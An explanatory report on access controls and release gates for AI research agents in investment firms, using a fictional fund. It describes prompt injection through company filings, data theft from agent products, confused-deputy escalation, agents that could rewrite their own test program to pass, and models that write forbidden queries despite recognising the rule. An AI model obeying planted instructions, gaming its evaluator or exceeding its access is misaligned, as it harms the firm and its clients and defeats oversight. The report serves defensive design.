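# Permissions for AI research agents in investment firms: data access, write access and the release of outputs to capital

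## Background: how a research agent gets from stored data to an investment

An AI research agent is a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) that plans and runs research using tools such as database queries and simulations. Investment firms use these agents to look for patterns in company, price and consumer data that might predict how a stock will perform. Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance* reports that three large firms are expanding their use of AI in investment research. Gregory Bond, Man Group's chief investment officer, said in Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI could succeed, but gains may flow to capital and early adopters* (2026) that the firm's agents propose hypotheses, write code and run tests alongside human researchers.

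A research agent in an investment firm often reads confidential data, and its results can influence how the firm invests. The firm therefore has to decide what the agent may read and change, and what must happen before anyone invests based on its output.

### Data lakes, lakehouses and the catalog

Many firms keep their data in a data lake, a large store that many teams read. Armbrust, Ghodsi and colleagues (2021), in *Lakehouse*, describe it as low-cost storage that holds files in generic, usually open formats. Teams can put almost anything there, from price histories to scanned contracts. But this storage manages only files, and a single table of card purchases may consist of thousands of them. An update that changes several files can stop halfway, leaving new rows in some and old rows in others.

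A lakehouse keeps the cheap files and adds a management layer, which includes the catalog. The catalog records which files make up each version of each table, so an update takes effect completely or not at all, and users can return to an earlier version. When a program requests a table, the catalog can also check whether that program has an entitlement (a recorded right to read or change particular data) before issuing credentials for the underlying files, and it can log each access. Armbrust and colleagues worked at Databricks, which builds a lakehouse, so their case for replacing older databases deserves some caution, more than the ordinary claim that a catalog can check access. The check protects the data only if every request goes through the catalog, because an agent that holds an old storage password can read the files directly.

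### How a tool call becomes a query

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as AI models that act for a user by calling tools repeatedly in a loop. The model only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, gives the model a list of available tools and scans its output for calls to them.

Suppose a researcher asks whether card spending at restaurant chains forecasts their sales. The model writes a request that names the query tool and contains a database query. The harness extracts the request, connects to the lakehouse with a credential and submits the query. The catalog checks the credential against the entitlements on record. If the entitlements cover the query, the harness adds the returned rows to the model's context, the text the model works from, and the model writes its next request.

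The catalog checks a credential. In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder call the entity to which a system grants authorizations a "principal", which makes it the unit of accountability. If the harness connects with the researcher's own login, the agent can read whatever the researcher can, and the log shows the researcher's name. A separate account for the agent can have narrower access.

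The same tutorial states the principle of least privilege, which holds that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to examine when someone suspects misuse. Agents make the principle harder to apply. The developer of a phone app knows what the app does and can list its permissions at installation, whereas a user gives an agent its job in a sentence and may change it in the next. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent that must post a comment on one issue in a project tracker. It needs write access to one comment box and nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs that access.

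Prompt injection occurs when an agent wrongly treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. The model receives the researcher's request and the retrieved documents as one body of text and cannot reliably tell which parts carry authority. For example, an outsider could hide an instruction in a company report for any AI reader to copy other files into its summary. Blocking all new instructions would not work, because agents legitimately learn from what they read, such as a tool's documentation. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish legitimate instructions from injected ones by where they came from and how far they change the task. They also doubt that a model can police itself, because a monitor that correctly denies access 99% of the time still fails 1% of the time, and an attacker can exploit those failures. This is a strong reason to put permissions outside the model, in the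 catalog and the harness.

### The example fund

A fictional fund manages $1 billion and buys card-transaction data from a vendor. Its research agent searches that data for signals, which are rules or models that forecast returns and inform investment decisions. The fund's lakehouse holds seven tables.

| Table | Contents | Why it is sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| card_spend | Card purchases by merchant and day | The vendor's license restricts its use, and spending patterns may identify people |
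| filings | Companies' published reports | The text is public, but outsiders write it, so it can carry a prompt injection |
| prices_research | Past prices for developing signals | An error here distorts every simulation |
| prices_holdout | Later prices, kept back for the final test | A signal tuned on these prices can no longer get a fair test |
| positions | What the fund owns today | A competitor could trade against it |
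| deal_files | Confidential papers on unannounced mergers and financings | Trading on them could be insider dealing |
| live_parameters | Settings of the signals now in use | A changed number changes the fund's trades |

The fund splits its prices into two tables because agents search by trying an idea, looking at the result and revising. If those results come from the same period as the final test, the agent gradually fits its signals to that period, and a good final score proves little. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoScientist-Quant*, identified this overlap in earlier agent systems. They also found two faults in the evaluation code they had inherited from prior work, one of which computed accuracy figures over the full sample instead of only the declared test segment. That bug could not have had this effect if the evaluation program had been denied access to the later prices during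 the search. *AQuA* (2026), which presents another research agent, similarly confines the search to sealed data paths and uses separate metrics for selecting and reporting results.

### From hypothesis to order

The agent at the example fund starts with the hypothesis that when card receipts at a restaurant chain speed up, the chain will report strong sales some weeks later and its shares will rise on the news. It queries card_spend for weekly receipts and queries filings for the sales that companies later reported. Then it writes code that scores each stock daily.

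*Auto-Alpha* (Cai, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which describes a working research agent at the AI company StepFun, defines a factor as an executable scoring rule that ranks stocks by expected relative return, using information available at the time. The condition about time is easy to break. First-quarter sales cover the months up to March, but the public may learn of them only in May, so a simulation that uses them in April relies on information that was not yet public. Auto-Alpha's data environment therefore exposes financial records by disclosure date. In the usual sequence for the coding step, according to the survey *Agentic Trading* (2026), the system parses the hypothesis, maps it to code templates, generates the code and runs it in a sandbox (an isolated environment where a faulty program can do little harm) before a backtest.

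A backtest simulates a signal on past data. One common measure of the result is the Rank IC, or rank information coefficient. For each day, the program ranks all stocks by score and by the return that followed, then computes the correlation between the two rankings. A value of 1 would mean a perfect forecast and 0 no relation. Signals that firms consider useful can have a Rank IC very near zero. Across the 105 signals in the library of Cai and colleagues, the median one-day Rank IC was 0.0301. A simulated portfolio of 300 stocks, chosen with all the signals together, still returned 16.81% a year after stated costs over 2020–2026, against 1.71% for the CSI 1000, a price index of Chinese shares. Cai and colleagues present this as a retrospective illustration and warn that repeated use of one evaluation period can produce selection bias.

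The next step is review. In Auto-Alpha, a separate language model checks for leaks of future information and for code that does not match the stated idea. A quantitative review covers performance, turnover and overlap with existing signals, and a person confirms each addition to the signal library. After its initial phase, the system produced 420 implementations, of which 62 became new library signals. AutoScientist-Quant automates more of the selection, with one controller that directs the search for signals, picks a subset of them and tunes the forecasting model that uses them. Both papers report simulated returns, so they offer little evidence about the later steps, where money is at stake.

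Once the example fund approves a signal, someone enters its settings in live_parameters, and a production program computes new scores every day. A portfolio rule converts the scores into position sizes. The rule that Li and colleagues simulate holds the 50 stocks with the highest scores and replaces at most five a day. If the example fund invested all its money this way in equal positions, each position would be $20 million, and one day's scores could cause $100 million of sales and $100 million of purchases. Another program sends the orders. Nobody at the fund has to look at individual trades, so the steps before the signal goes live matter a great deal.

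| Step | Permission the fund can set | Where the fund can stop the output |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Which documents the agent may read | A researcher drops the idea |
| Query | Which tables, columns and dates the credential covers | The query fails at the catalog |
| Code | Which software packages, network connections and folders the code may use | The run fails in the sandbox |
| Backtest | Read access to prices_research, with no right to edit the test program | The result misses a preset threshold |
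| Review | Who may approve | The reviewer rejects the signal |
| Live signal | Who may write to live_parameters | A second person declines the change |
| Position size | Who may raise the signal's capital limit | The limit caps the position |
| Order | Which account may send orders | An automatic check blocks the order |

Auto-Alpha has a similar rule against editing the test program. The agent may change its signal and certain settings, but not the evaluator. An agent that could rewrite its own test could pass it without a better signal.

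The release gate is the check that an output must pass before it can influence how the firm allocates capital. In the example fund, it comes between review and the live signal. Saving a result is different from releasing it. Auto-Alpha stores a candidate before the audit and adds the findings afterwards, which is harmless as long as no trading program uses unapproved candidates. The gate must also be the only way to influence allocation, but anyone with write access to live_parameters can move money without passing it. Altering card_spend is a less obvious way around the gate, because a live signal that reads it every morning will then trade differently.

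Separation of duties addresses the first of these gaps. *SoD*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as the principle that no user should have enough privileges to misuse the system alone. For example, the person who authorizes a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it. A firm can enforce the principle by fixing roles that no one may combine, or at the moment of access, for example by requiring two people for an operation. In the example fund, therefore, neither the agent nor the researcher who directs it should be able to write the agent's signal into live_parameters alone.

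### Three kinds of failure

Data may reach someone who should not have it. The agent might read deal_files while looking for background on a restaurant chain and mention a pending merger in a report that goes to the trading desk. Or a planted instruction might make the agent send rows from positions to an outside address. Christodorescu and colleagues analyze eleven attacks on real agent systems, including data theft through Microsoft Copilot and Claude Code. Saltzer and Schroeder call the protection needed here "confinement", which means that a borrowed program may have access to data but cannot release it. Review at the release gate comes too late, because the leak can happen during a query for a signal that nobody ever submits.

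An agent can also damage production data without leaking anything or creating a new signal. Suppose it deletes rows in card_spend that look like duplicates, but some of them were genuine purchases. Every live signal that uses the table will then reflect a drop in spending that never happened. Tagliabue and Greco (2025), in *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents*, propose that agents write only to an isolated branch of the data and have no permission to merge it into production, so that a person has to review the change. Their company, Bauplan Labs, offers a lakehouse that works this way. They add that people can always restore an earlier version of a table. This repairs the data but does not reverse trades that the fund has already made.

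Finally, a bad signal may receive capital even if every query was permitted and every table is correct. One cause is chance. Bond argues in Korea JoongAng Daily that a firm that now screens a thousand ideas instead of ten must demand more proof of each, because the best-looking one is more likely to be a fluke. Another cause is trading costs. Li and colleagues retested an earlier agent system, AlphaAgent, with their corrected evaluation code. When they added its signals to a standard set called Alpha158, the average daily correlation between forecasts and returns was 0.030, but the simulated portfolio trailed the CSI 300 index by 1.0% a year after costs. With the same type of forecasting model, the standard set alone reached a correlation of only 0.010 but trailed the index by 0.1%, so a reviewer who looked only at forecasting accuracy would have chosen the version with the lower return.

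## Three views on who should release an agent's output to the portfolio

At the example fund, a signal starts to move money when someone enters its settings in live_parameters. The fund has to decide who may do that when an agent wrote the signal. Some firms have a person or a committee approve every strategy. Others plan to let agents decide within a mandate and limits written by people. Engineers who build data platforms propose treating the agent as possibly wrong or manipulated, and accepting its work only if it passes checks that the agent cannot alter.

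### A committee approves every strategy

Man Group, which manages more than $225 billion according to FIA's *Man Group's Forterre* (2026), has described its approval process in some detail. Its quantitative equity unit, Man Numeric, built a research agent system called AlphaGPT. Bloomberg Law's *Man Group Says Agentic AI Is Now Devising Quant Trading Signals* (2025) reported in July that the unit had begun using it.

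The newsletter AI Street described three agent roles in November 2025. An idea generator proposes hypotheses. A code implementer writes each one as a program that runs on the firm's own research software. An evaluator then checks statistical significance, risk and whether the idea makes economic sense.

Gary Collier, Man Group's chief technology officer, explained the first of these steps on a Bloomberg podcast in July 2026. He said that agents read academic papers and labeled datasets and consider whether the economic hypotheses in them are worth testing, according to The Transcript Desk's edited transcript, *One of the World’s Largest Hedge Funds on Its 86x Growth*. The system names its hypothesis and writes out the reasoning in English. Tushara Fernando, the firm's head of data and AI, added that it does this before writing any code.

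The order matters because an agent can invent a new explanation to fit the backtest. Suppose the example fund's agent predicts that rising card receipts will lift restaurant shares, but the backtest shows that the shares fell. The agent could reverse the rule and explain that investors had already paid too much for busy chains. A worthless signal with a 2.5% chance of passing the test in the predicted direction has a 5% chance if the agent can choose the direction afterwards. Ziang Fang, a senior portfolio manager at Man Numeric, said in AI Street's *Inside Man Group’s AlphaGPT* that the firm forbids both people and agents from making such reversals.

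Fang also said that people review every step and that developers inspect the code line by line before implementation. According to the interview's introduction, AlphaGPT proposes, codes and backtests a signal before any person sees the output. These accounts can both be true if people review the logged steps after the run. The agents log a reason for each decision, which he thinks gives more visibility than human researchers always provide. The log is limited as evidence, because a language model generates its stated reason as text, and that reason may differ from what produced the result.

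A signal goes into live trading if it meets the investment committee's thresholds, which are the same ones the firm applies to human research. Monitoring tools then compare the signal's live results with its research results and with the decay the firm expected, since signals tend to weaken over time.

Collier's argument for this process rests on responsibility. Man Group is a regulated business with a fiduciary duty to act in its clients' interests, and he said the firm never wants "The AI did it" to be its only explanation for a trade. He added that the firm typically holds positions for days to months, so its trading decisions are explainable, unlike those of high-frequency traders who use huge neural networks. When a host asked what held the firm back, he said that changing the organization quickly and safely was a bigger obstacle than any shortage of computing power or data. Someone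 who sees the problem this way would accept a slow committee. WatersTechnology's *Man Group sees alpha-generating strategies from agentic AI* also reports him saying that human committees still vet the strategies that agents originate.

The committee approves strategies, and programs can then make many trades under each one. FIA puts Man Group's trading volume at about $9 trillion a year, or roughly $36 billion per trading day. No committee could examine that much trading order by order, so its approval covers a rule and the evidence for it, and the firm relies on monitoring to detect when the rule stops working.

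Public figures on how many strategies have passed are hard to reconcile, because the later one is smaller. Hedgeweek, relaying a Bloomberg report of July 2025, cited Fang as saying that AlphaGPT had produced several dozen signals approved for live trading. A year later Collier said he thought "15 or 20 models" had gone all the way through at the last count. A trading model can combine several signals, which might explain the difference, but neither source defines its unit, and the two men may have counted different things. Neither figure comes with the number of candidates that people rejected, so the figures are little help in judging how strict the committee is.

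### People set the mandate and agents decide within it

The case for giving agents more authority starts from how little people have time to examine. Ang, Azimbayev and Kim (2026) argue in *The Self-Driving Portfolio* that the limited attention of decision-makers constrains large investors more than anything else, including data and models. They estimate that a chief investment officer can oversee perhaps 10 to 15 departments and that an analyst can cover 10 to 20 stocks in depth. An investment committee meets monthly or quarterly for a few hours, and its decisions have to hold until the next meeting. If a firm adds agents but keeps all these stages of human review, it will produce research faster but still act on it at the old pace.

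In their alternative, people still write one document, the investment policy statement, which institutional investors already use to set their objectives, permitted assets and tolerance for risk. The analysis that follows is done by 44 agents. Some forecast returns for 18 asset classes, such as large US companies or gold. Another 21 each build a portfolio by a different method, review two competing proposals and vote. An agent in the role of chief investment officer combines the proposals into one allocation.

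Under the policy statement, the agents may never breach a hard limit, such as the list of permitted assets, but they may miss a soft target if they explain why in a memo to the board. Ang and colleagues ran the system once, in March 2026, and it met the hard limits but missed two soft targets.

| Limit in the policy statement | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking error (how far returns may stray from a portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds) of at most 6% | Hard | 2.41% |
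| Expected volatility between 8% and 12% | Soft | 7.54% |
| Largest fall from a peak of at most 25% | Soft | 25.6%, in a simulation of the same weights over 1996–2026 |

The memo goes to a committee, which can approve or reject the allocation. So even under this argument for delegation, people still decide whether to release the output, though they give up control of the earlier steps. Committee approval is practical for an institution that sets its broad allocation a few times a year, but it would be much harder for a fund whose signals change positions every morning.

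The memo may also be difficult to challenge. In the March run, the chief investment officer agent gave a weight of only 3.1% to the method that the agents' vote had ranked first, and its largest weight, 11.1%, to a method ranked 19th. Ang and colleagues defend this as a deliberate preference for portfolios close to the average of all the proposals. Their explanation is reasonable, but an agent could defend a poor choice just as fluently, and a committee with a few hours to review the memo would struggle to tell the difference.

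In this design, an agent acting as chief risk officer enforces the hard limits, although ordinary code does the calculations. A separate "meta agent" compares old forecasts with what happened and rewrites the other agents' code and prompts. If the example fund copied this design, it would have to keep the limits where no agent can edit them, as it does with its test program.

Ang and colleagues concede that nobody can cleanly backtest such a system, because language models have learned from text about the years the test covers. They present the run as an illustration of the process and say it is not evidence of outperformance. All three co-founded Altbridge, which has a commercial interest in the idea.

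Several funds say they work this way, or plan to. Apoorva Mehta, who co-founded the grocery delivery company Instacart, started a hedge fund called Abundance in 2025. News India Times' *Hedge Fund Launched By Instacart Co-Founder Has AI Call Shots* reports that the fund's agents pick stocks, size positions and execute trades. Mehta argues much as Ang and colleagues do, and adds that an exceptional investor's process stays locked in that person's mind. He said Abundance had beaten multiple indexes but would not name them. The firm trades mostly its own capital, so its founders and backers bear most of the losses from a mistake. According to the same article, Ken Griffin, the founder of the hedge fund Citadel, argued in late 2025 that generative AI was not helping hedge funds beat the market.

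Lumenai (2026) announced in April 2026 that it would launch a fund with agents "serving as decision-makers". The agents would find and evaluate shares to buy or bet against, and manage the risk. People would concentrate on governance, risk supervision and strategy. The disclosures at the end of the release are more cautious than the headline, stating that the agents operate within set objectives and constraints, that the description does not imply unsupervised decisions, and that human portfolio managers and risk staff keep ultimate responsibility for oversight.

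Lumenai expected to launch its fund around June 1, 2026, subject to operational and regulatory preparations, according to Hedgeweek's *Lumenai plans launch of fully agentic AI hedge fund*. When it was announced, the fund had no operating history and was not accepting subscriptions. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public confirmation of a launch and no published results. Its claim to be the first institutional fund of its kind is also open to doubt, because Phasic (2026) had already announced a fund, running since August 2025, in which an AI system adjusts positions in large US companies under automatic limits applied before and after each trade. Phasic's announcement includes no return figures.

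### Poesis and its week of autonomous trading

Poesis, a California firm with 10 employees, combines agent decisions with human approval. In a job advertisement, *Head of Engineering*, the firm says it runs autonomous agents that predict markets, construct portfolios and manage risk. According to *Goldman Sachs and Capital Group Veterans Will Open Poesis's AI-Run Equity Strategy* (2026), a HedgeCo.Net report, agents in its main strategy, AI Clarity, do the research, propose trades and help to time them. But co-founder Alex Popa and the investment team set the risk framework, then review and approve every trade before execution.

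Poesis can do this because it trades slowly. AI Clarity holds 80 to 100 large US stocks and aims to keep each for about three years. With 90 stocks, it would replace about 30 a year, not counting changes in position size and trades that hedge against market falls. The portfolio rule described earlier for the example fund can replace five stocks a day, or about 1,250 a year. At an hour per replacement, one person would need less than a week of working time a year at Poesis and more than seven months at the example fund.

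AI Clarity has traded its founders' money since August 2026, and Poesis plans to admit outside investors in early 2027. The strategy lost 0.3% in October, according to people familiar with its performance, while the S&P 500 fell by almost 1%. One month is far too short to judge a strategy with a three-year holding period.

Before this, Poesis had let teams of agents run two strategies for a week without human involvement, according to The Insider, a Russian outlet summarizing a Bloomberg report. One strategy invested for the long term in the style of Warren Buffett. The other traded quickly and was market-neutral, meaning it aimed to profit whether the market rose or fell. Both stayed within their mandates. The summary doesn't include returns or specify whether the agents traded real money.

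Even with returns, a firm could learn almost nothing about skill in a week. For example, a good strategy might beat its benchmark by an average of 5% a year, with a typical deviation of 10% a year around that average. In a single week, its expected advantage would be about 0.1% and the typical deviation about 1.4%. It would beat the benchmark in roughly 53% of weeks, compared with 50% for a strategy with no skill.

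The result on mandates is only slightly more informative. An agent with a 5% chance of breaching its mandate in any given week, independent of other weeks, would probably get through one week without a breach, but it would have only about a 7% chance of getting through a year. One week of results also doesn't distinguish agents that never attempted a forbidden trade from agents that attempted one but were stopped by an automatic limit. That difference matters to a fund that wants to remove human approval, because the limit might not cover the next kind of mistake.

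### The platform checks an untrusted agent

A firm could also design its controls so that nobody needs to trust the agent's judgment. Tagliabue and Greco, who proposed isolated data branches for agents, take this idea from proof-carrying code. The party that will run a program states its safety conditions in advance, and the supplier must provide evidence that the program meets them. The supplier's reputation then matters less, because the evidence is hard to fake.

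In their version, the owner of the data writes a verifier, a program that examines the agent's branch and blocks the merge if the branch fails its tests. The example fund could write a verifier for card_spend that requires every merchant in yesterday's table to appear in today's and rejects any edit that changes total spending by more than 1%. It would block an agent from deleting genuine purchases worth 3% of the total but would let a deletion of 0.5% through. The verifier can't catch errors its author didn't think to test for, and Tagliabue and Greco claim only that agents would push silent bugs into production no more than people do.

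Tagliabue and Greco, whose company sells the platform, built a prototype that they present as a demonstration of feasibility and not as a full experiment. A data pipeline had failed because the software packages NumPy 2.0 and pandas 2.0 were incompatible, and an agent had to read the logs, find the cause and repair it. Success varied greatly between language models. When GPT-5-mini failed, the lakehouse showed no disruption or unsafe behavior. Because the fault was an ordinary software conflict, the prototype offers little evidence about agents manipulated through prompt injection.

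Tagliabue and Greco make their argument for data pipelines. Applying it to capital is an extension, and it carries over only in part. Before the example fund accepted a signal, its platform could check that:

- the code reads only approved tables and gives the same result when the platform runs it again
- the backtest uses company figures only from their disclosure dates
- the agent has not changed the test program
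- turnover and position sizes stay within set limits.

The platform could also run the finished signal on prices_holdout, which the agent has never seen. These checks would exclude a lot of broken research, but none of them can establish that the signal will make money. The owner of a table can often describe today what a correct table looks like, but no one can know whether a forecast is correct until later. A verifier for capital therefore needs a threshold for how much evidence is enough, and a person has to choose it.

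Balyasny Asset Management, which has about 180 investment teams, has put some of this approach into practice. According to OpenAI's *How Balyasny Asset Management built an AI research engine* (2026), a central group of 20 people builds the agent frameworks, tools and compliance guardrails. Each investment team adapts the agents to its own markets, with access only to certain data and tools. About 95% of the teams use the system. The account is self-reported and published by OpenAI, which sells Balyasny the models. It does not explain how the platform enforces the access limits or how often they have failed.

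Central guardrails let the group correct a fault once for all 180 teams, but a fault that nobody notices also affects all of them. In this account, Balyasny's agents inform human decisions, so the platform limits what the agents can access while people still commit the money.

### Four questions that divide the views

Supporters of the three views could agree on most of the example fund's controls and still disagree about whether a person must approve the restaurant signal. Much of that disagreement depends on four factual questions.

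The main attraction of platform checks is that they limit the damage an agent's mistakes can do. If the agent cannot open deal_files or write to production tables, many mistakes end as a failed query or a discarded branch. But an agent can also do harm with access it legitimately has. If the fund lets it read positions to avoid duplicating existing trades, it can reveal those positions in a report that the wrong people read. Tighter limits reduce this risk but also make the agent less useful, since some good ideas come from combining tables that nobody had thought to combine.

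There are reasons to doubt that tests reliably separate good signals from bad ones. If they did, a committee would have little to add. Sury's *Keeping Humans in the Loop* describes research on trading strategies built on language models, whose simulated returns looked extraordinary. When the strategies were tested on dates after the model's training data ended, even the best-performing agents lost at least half their performance. The finding counts against automatic release, but a committee adds no protection either if its members approve signals because of the same misleading backtest.

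**Do reviewers catch what the tests miss, at the rate agents work?** According to AI Street, AlphaGPT can produce a viable research concept in minutes, where people needed days. Suppose the example fund's agent submits 100 signals a week to two reviewers who each work 40 hours. That leaves 48 minutes of reviewer time per signal to read the code, question the hypothesis and look for leaked future data. The fund could let an evaluator agent discard most candidates, as Man Group does, but then people would never see the good signals it wrongly rejects, and the reviewers would still have to find the faults it missed in the rest. Ang and colleagues would expect the reviewers to become the bottleneck. Supporters of committee approval could reply that a fund needs only a few good signals and can submit fewer.

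**Are loss limits enough without reviewers?** The example fund could skip human approval, give every new signal $2 million and shut it off after a loss of $200,000. If 50 signals failed separately and each stopped on time, the fund would lose $10 million, or 1% of its capital, which it might accept in return for moving faster. But if all 50 read the same damaged card_spend table, they could buy the same shares on the same morning and then try to sell them together. Their own selling would push prices down, and each could lose more than its limit allows. A weak signal might also lose a little to trading costs each month without ever reaching its limit. Nor can a loss limit undo a leak, such as the agent disclosing a confidential merger from deal_files.

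## Read access: whose permissions the agent carries and how they are enforced

The agent can't leak the contents of deal_files if it never receives them, so the example fund has to decide what the agent may read before the first query runs. What it can read depends largely on whose permissions it uses when it connects to the lakehouse.

### Borrowed permissions and separate accounts

An agent can use the researcher's login, which Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) call delegation in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*. This takes little work because the researcher's entitlements already exist, but people usually hold much more access than they use. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's finding that accounts across several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. Unused access does little harm while a researcher ignores it, but an agent that follows a planted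 instruction can use all of it. Their main example is a coding assistant that connects to the code-hosting site GitHub with a broad access token. The assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can reach. It needs only two read-only tools to summarize one project's open issues.

A separate account avoids the excess but creates a problem when several people share the agent. If the account can read positions because the portfolio team needs them, a junior researcher with no right to see positions could ask the agent which restaurant shares the fund owns. The catalog would approve the query because it checks only the agent's account. Security engineers call a program in this situation a confused deputy. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a phone app that has no permission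 to read the phone's location but gets the location through the settings app, which has that permission.

### The intersection rule on the fund's tables

The fund can avoid both problems by granting only what the user, the agent and the task all permit:

effective access = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ task's permissions

The symbol ∩ stands for intersection, so a query runs only if each of the three sets contains every permission the query needs. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei and Yang, 2026) defines a permission as a combination of table, column and operation, such as reading the amount column of card_spend. A query needs a permission for every column it uses, including columns used only to filter or join rows.

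Suppose the fund's head of US equity research asks the agent for the restaurant signal.

| Table | Her read access | Agent's account | Restaurant task | Effective access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| card_spend | US rows | All rows, no zip codes | Restaurant rows | US restaurant rows, no zip codes |
| filings | All | All | Restaurant companies | Restaurant companies' filings |
| prices_research | All | All | All | All |
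| prices_holdout | All | None | None | None |
| positions | None | All | None | None |
| deal_files | All | None | None | None |
| live_parameters | All | None | None | None |

The agent could have opened deal_files and also prices_holdout, which the fund withholds to keep the final test fair, if it had used only her login. Its own account alone would have let it read positions and card purchases outside the US, which she isn't allowed to see.

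The card_spend line combines two kinds of rule. A row rule adds a condition to every query. If the agent asks for total spending by merchant and day, the query engine (the program that runs queries on the lakehouse's tables) limits the query to US restaurants before it reads any data. A column rule removes or masks a column, here the customers' zip codes, which could help someone identify a cardholder.

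The fund can also write a single rule that bars agent accounts from every column with a certain tag, such as "personal". The owner of the data attaches the tag to sensitive columns. If the vendor adds customers' ages next month, the owner only has to tag the new column. The rule doesn't protect data that people forget to tag, including a copy that a researcher saved under another name.

Row and column rules can mislead research if they hide data without notice. Fei and Yang point out that some databases suppress restricted values without raising an error, which makes the resulting mistakes hard to trace. If nothing in a query result shows that card_spend's Canadian rows are hidden, an agent might compare a chain's US receipts with its worldwide sales and conclude that card data is useless. The engine should therefore report which rules it applied, without revealing the hidden rows.

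Offering only full access to a column or none is often too crude. Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL*, propose two intermediate settings. The owner can restrict a column to totals, averages and counts, or allow queries to use it only for selecting and joining rows. The fund could restrict the amount column to totals, because the restaurant signal needs weekly receipts and no individual purchases. But if a merchant had one customer on a given day, that day's total is the customer's purchase. A minimum group size would help, though someone could still work out a purchase by subtracting two totals that differ only by that purchase. Their method checks each query separately, and they leave such combinations out of scope.

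Someone also has to define the task's permissions. The fund could prepare a template for each common type of research, and the head of research would select the one for consumer companies. A program outside the model would then issue a credential that covers the template's tables and expires after, say, 30 minutes. The harness would hold this credential so that the agent never receives a password it could reuse. A language model could instead infer the permissions from the request, but it might make them too broad or too narrow, and an attacker could try to influence it.

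Some tasks will need more permissions than their template allows. Asking a person to approve each request is a weak control if people approve nearly everything, and Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. They propose that an agent start with a small baseline and lease extra permissions, up to a limit set by the owner. Each lease would use part of a budget that refills over time. The agent could see how much of the budget each option required before choosing, and could give back permissions it no longer needed. Parkinson and colleagues have not yet tested whether agents would respond to these budget charges.

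### Shared memory and cached results

When a credential expires, the agent can't run new queries with it, but the rows it has already read remain in its context and may also remain in places that the catalog doesn't control. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*, warn that data an agent writes to memory in one session can appear in another, for a different user.

Suppose the portfolio team asks the agent on Monday which restaurant shares the fund plans to sell. The agent reads the fund's positions, answers, and saves a note that the fund is reducing its stake in one chain. On Tuesday the junior researcher asks for background on the same chain, and the agent retrieves the note. The credential the agent carries on Tuesday gives no access to positions, and the catalog enforces that restriction, but the agent gets the information from the note without sending a query that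 the catalog could refuse.

A cache can cause the same leak without any language model. To save money, the harness might store query results and reuse them when someone repeats a query. If it looks up results only by the text of the query, a researcher with access to only US rows could receive the worldwide totals that a colleague requested earlier. The lookup should therefore include the effective permissions, and the harness should check them again if the fund has withdrawn an entitlement since the result was stored.

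The safest way to handle memory is to start every task with a new agent and delete its context afterwards. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) separates a permanent agent, which keeps long-term information, from short-lived agents that do the work. One filter limits each short-lived agent to the information its task requires, and another checks what it returns. A planted instruction in a short-lived agent's context outlasts the task only if it gets through the second filter.

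Resetting an agent's context also removes useful information, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out. The example fund could delete the data but keep lessons about method, such as that a vendor's weekly figures arrive two days late. If it wants to keep findings, each note needs a list of the tables it is based on, so that only people entitled to those tables can retrieve the note.

### Why the query engine should enforce the limits

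A simpler approach would be to describe the permissions in the agent's prompt and tell it to comply. Klisura, Khoury and colleagues tested whether language models can enforce database permissions this way in *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (first released in October 2025). They took Spider and BIRD, two public collections of questions about databases, and defined four roles for each database. One role could read everything, and the other three could read only some of the tables, some of the columns in every table, or a small set of non-sensitive data. This produced about 19,600 test cases from Spider and 35,800 from BIRD. In each case the model had to write a query or refuse, and a program worked out the correct decision.

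The study compared three designs. In the first, a single model decides whether to allow a request and writes the query in one step. In the second, one model writes the query and another checks it against the policy. In the third, a model gets additional training on examples of the behavior. The scores measure how well a system refuses forbidden requests without refusing legitimate ones, with 1 as the maximum. On Spider, adding a second model to check queries raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.797 to 0.877. The small model Mistral-7B scored 0.933 on Spider after additional training on it, but only 0.663 on BIRD, whose databases it had not trained on.

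Longer policies made matters worse. The table gives the share of requests in BIRD that each design wrongly permitted.

| Average length of the policy | One model decides | A second model checks | Additional training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,700 characters | 12.8% | 5.5% | 8.0% |
| 8,000 characters | 22.8% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| 22,700 characters | 19.2% | 33.0% | 40.0% |

These percentages need some caution. Klisura and colleagues also report that the two-model design caught 97.4% of forbidden requests under the longest policies, which cannot be right if it let a third of them through. The 97.4% may refer to permitted requests instead. Another of their scores is supposed to be the average of two numbers but is higher than both. The general decline is more believable than any single figure. It matters to a large firm because describing access to a data lake with thousands of tables would take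 a very long prompt, whereas the example fund could describe access to seven tables in a page.

The models in that study were small or inexpensive, but two papers from July 2026 tested stronger ones. Fei and Yang built 21,502 cases on 53 databases, with roles that four reviewers checked for plausibility. GPT-5 had a relatively low but nonzero rate of violations on Spider, and every model did worse on the two harder collections. A specialized model from Snowflake, which writes good queries when it has unrestricted access, violated the policy in 65.1% of the cases based on BIRD. Some models reasoned correctly that a request was forbidden and then wrote the query anyway.

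Miyamoto and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the rules for each column and told it to refuse if it could not comply. It broke the rules in 20.41% of queries on their version of Spider and 17.80% on their version of BIRD. Between a third and a half of the questions, in their natural form, called for restricted data, so ordinary research would probably produce fewer violations. Newer models may also follow the rules more often.

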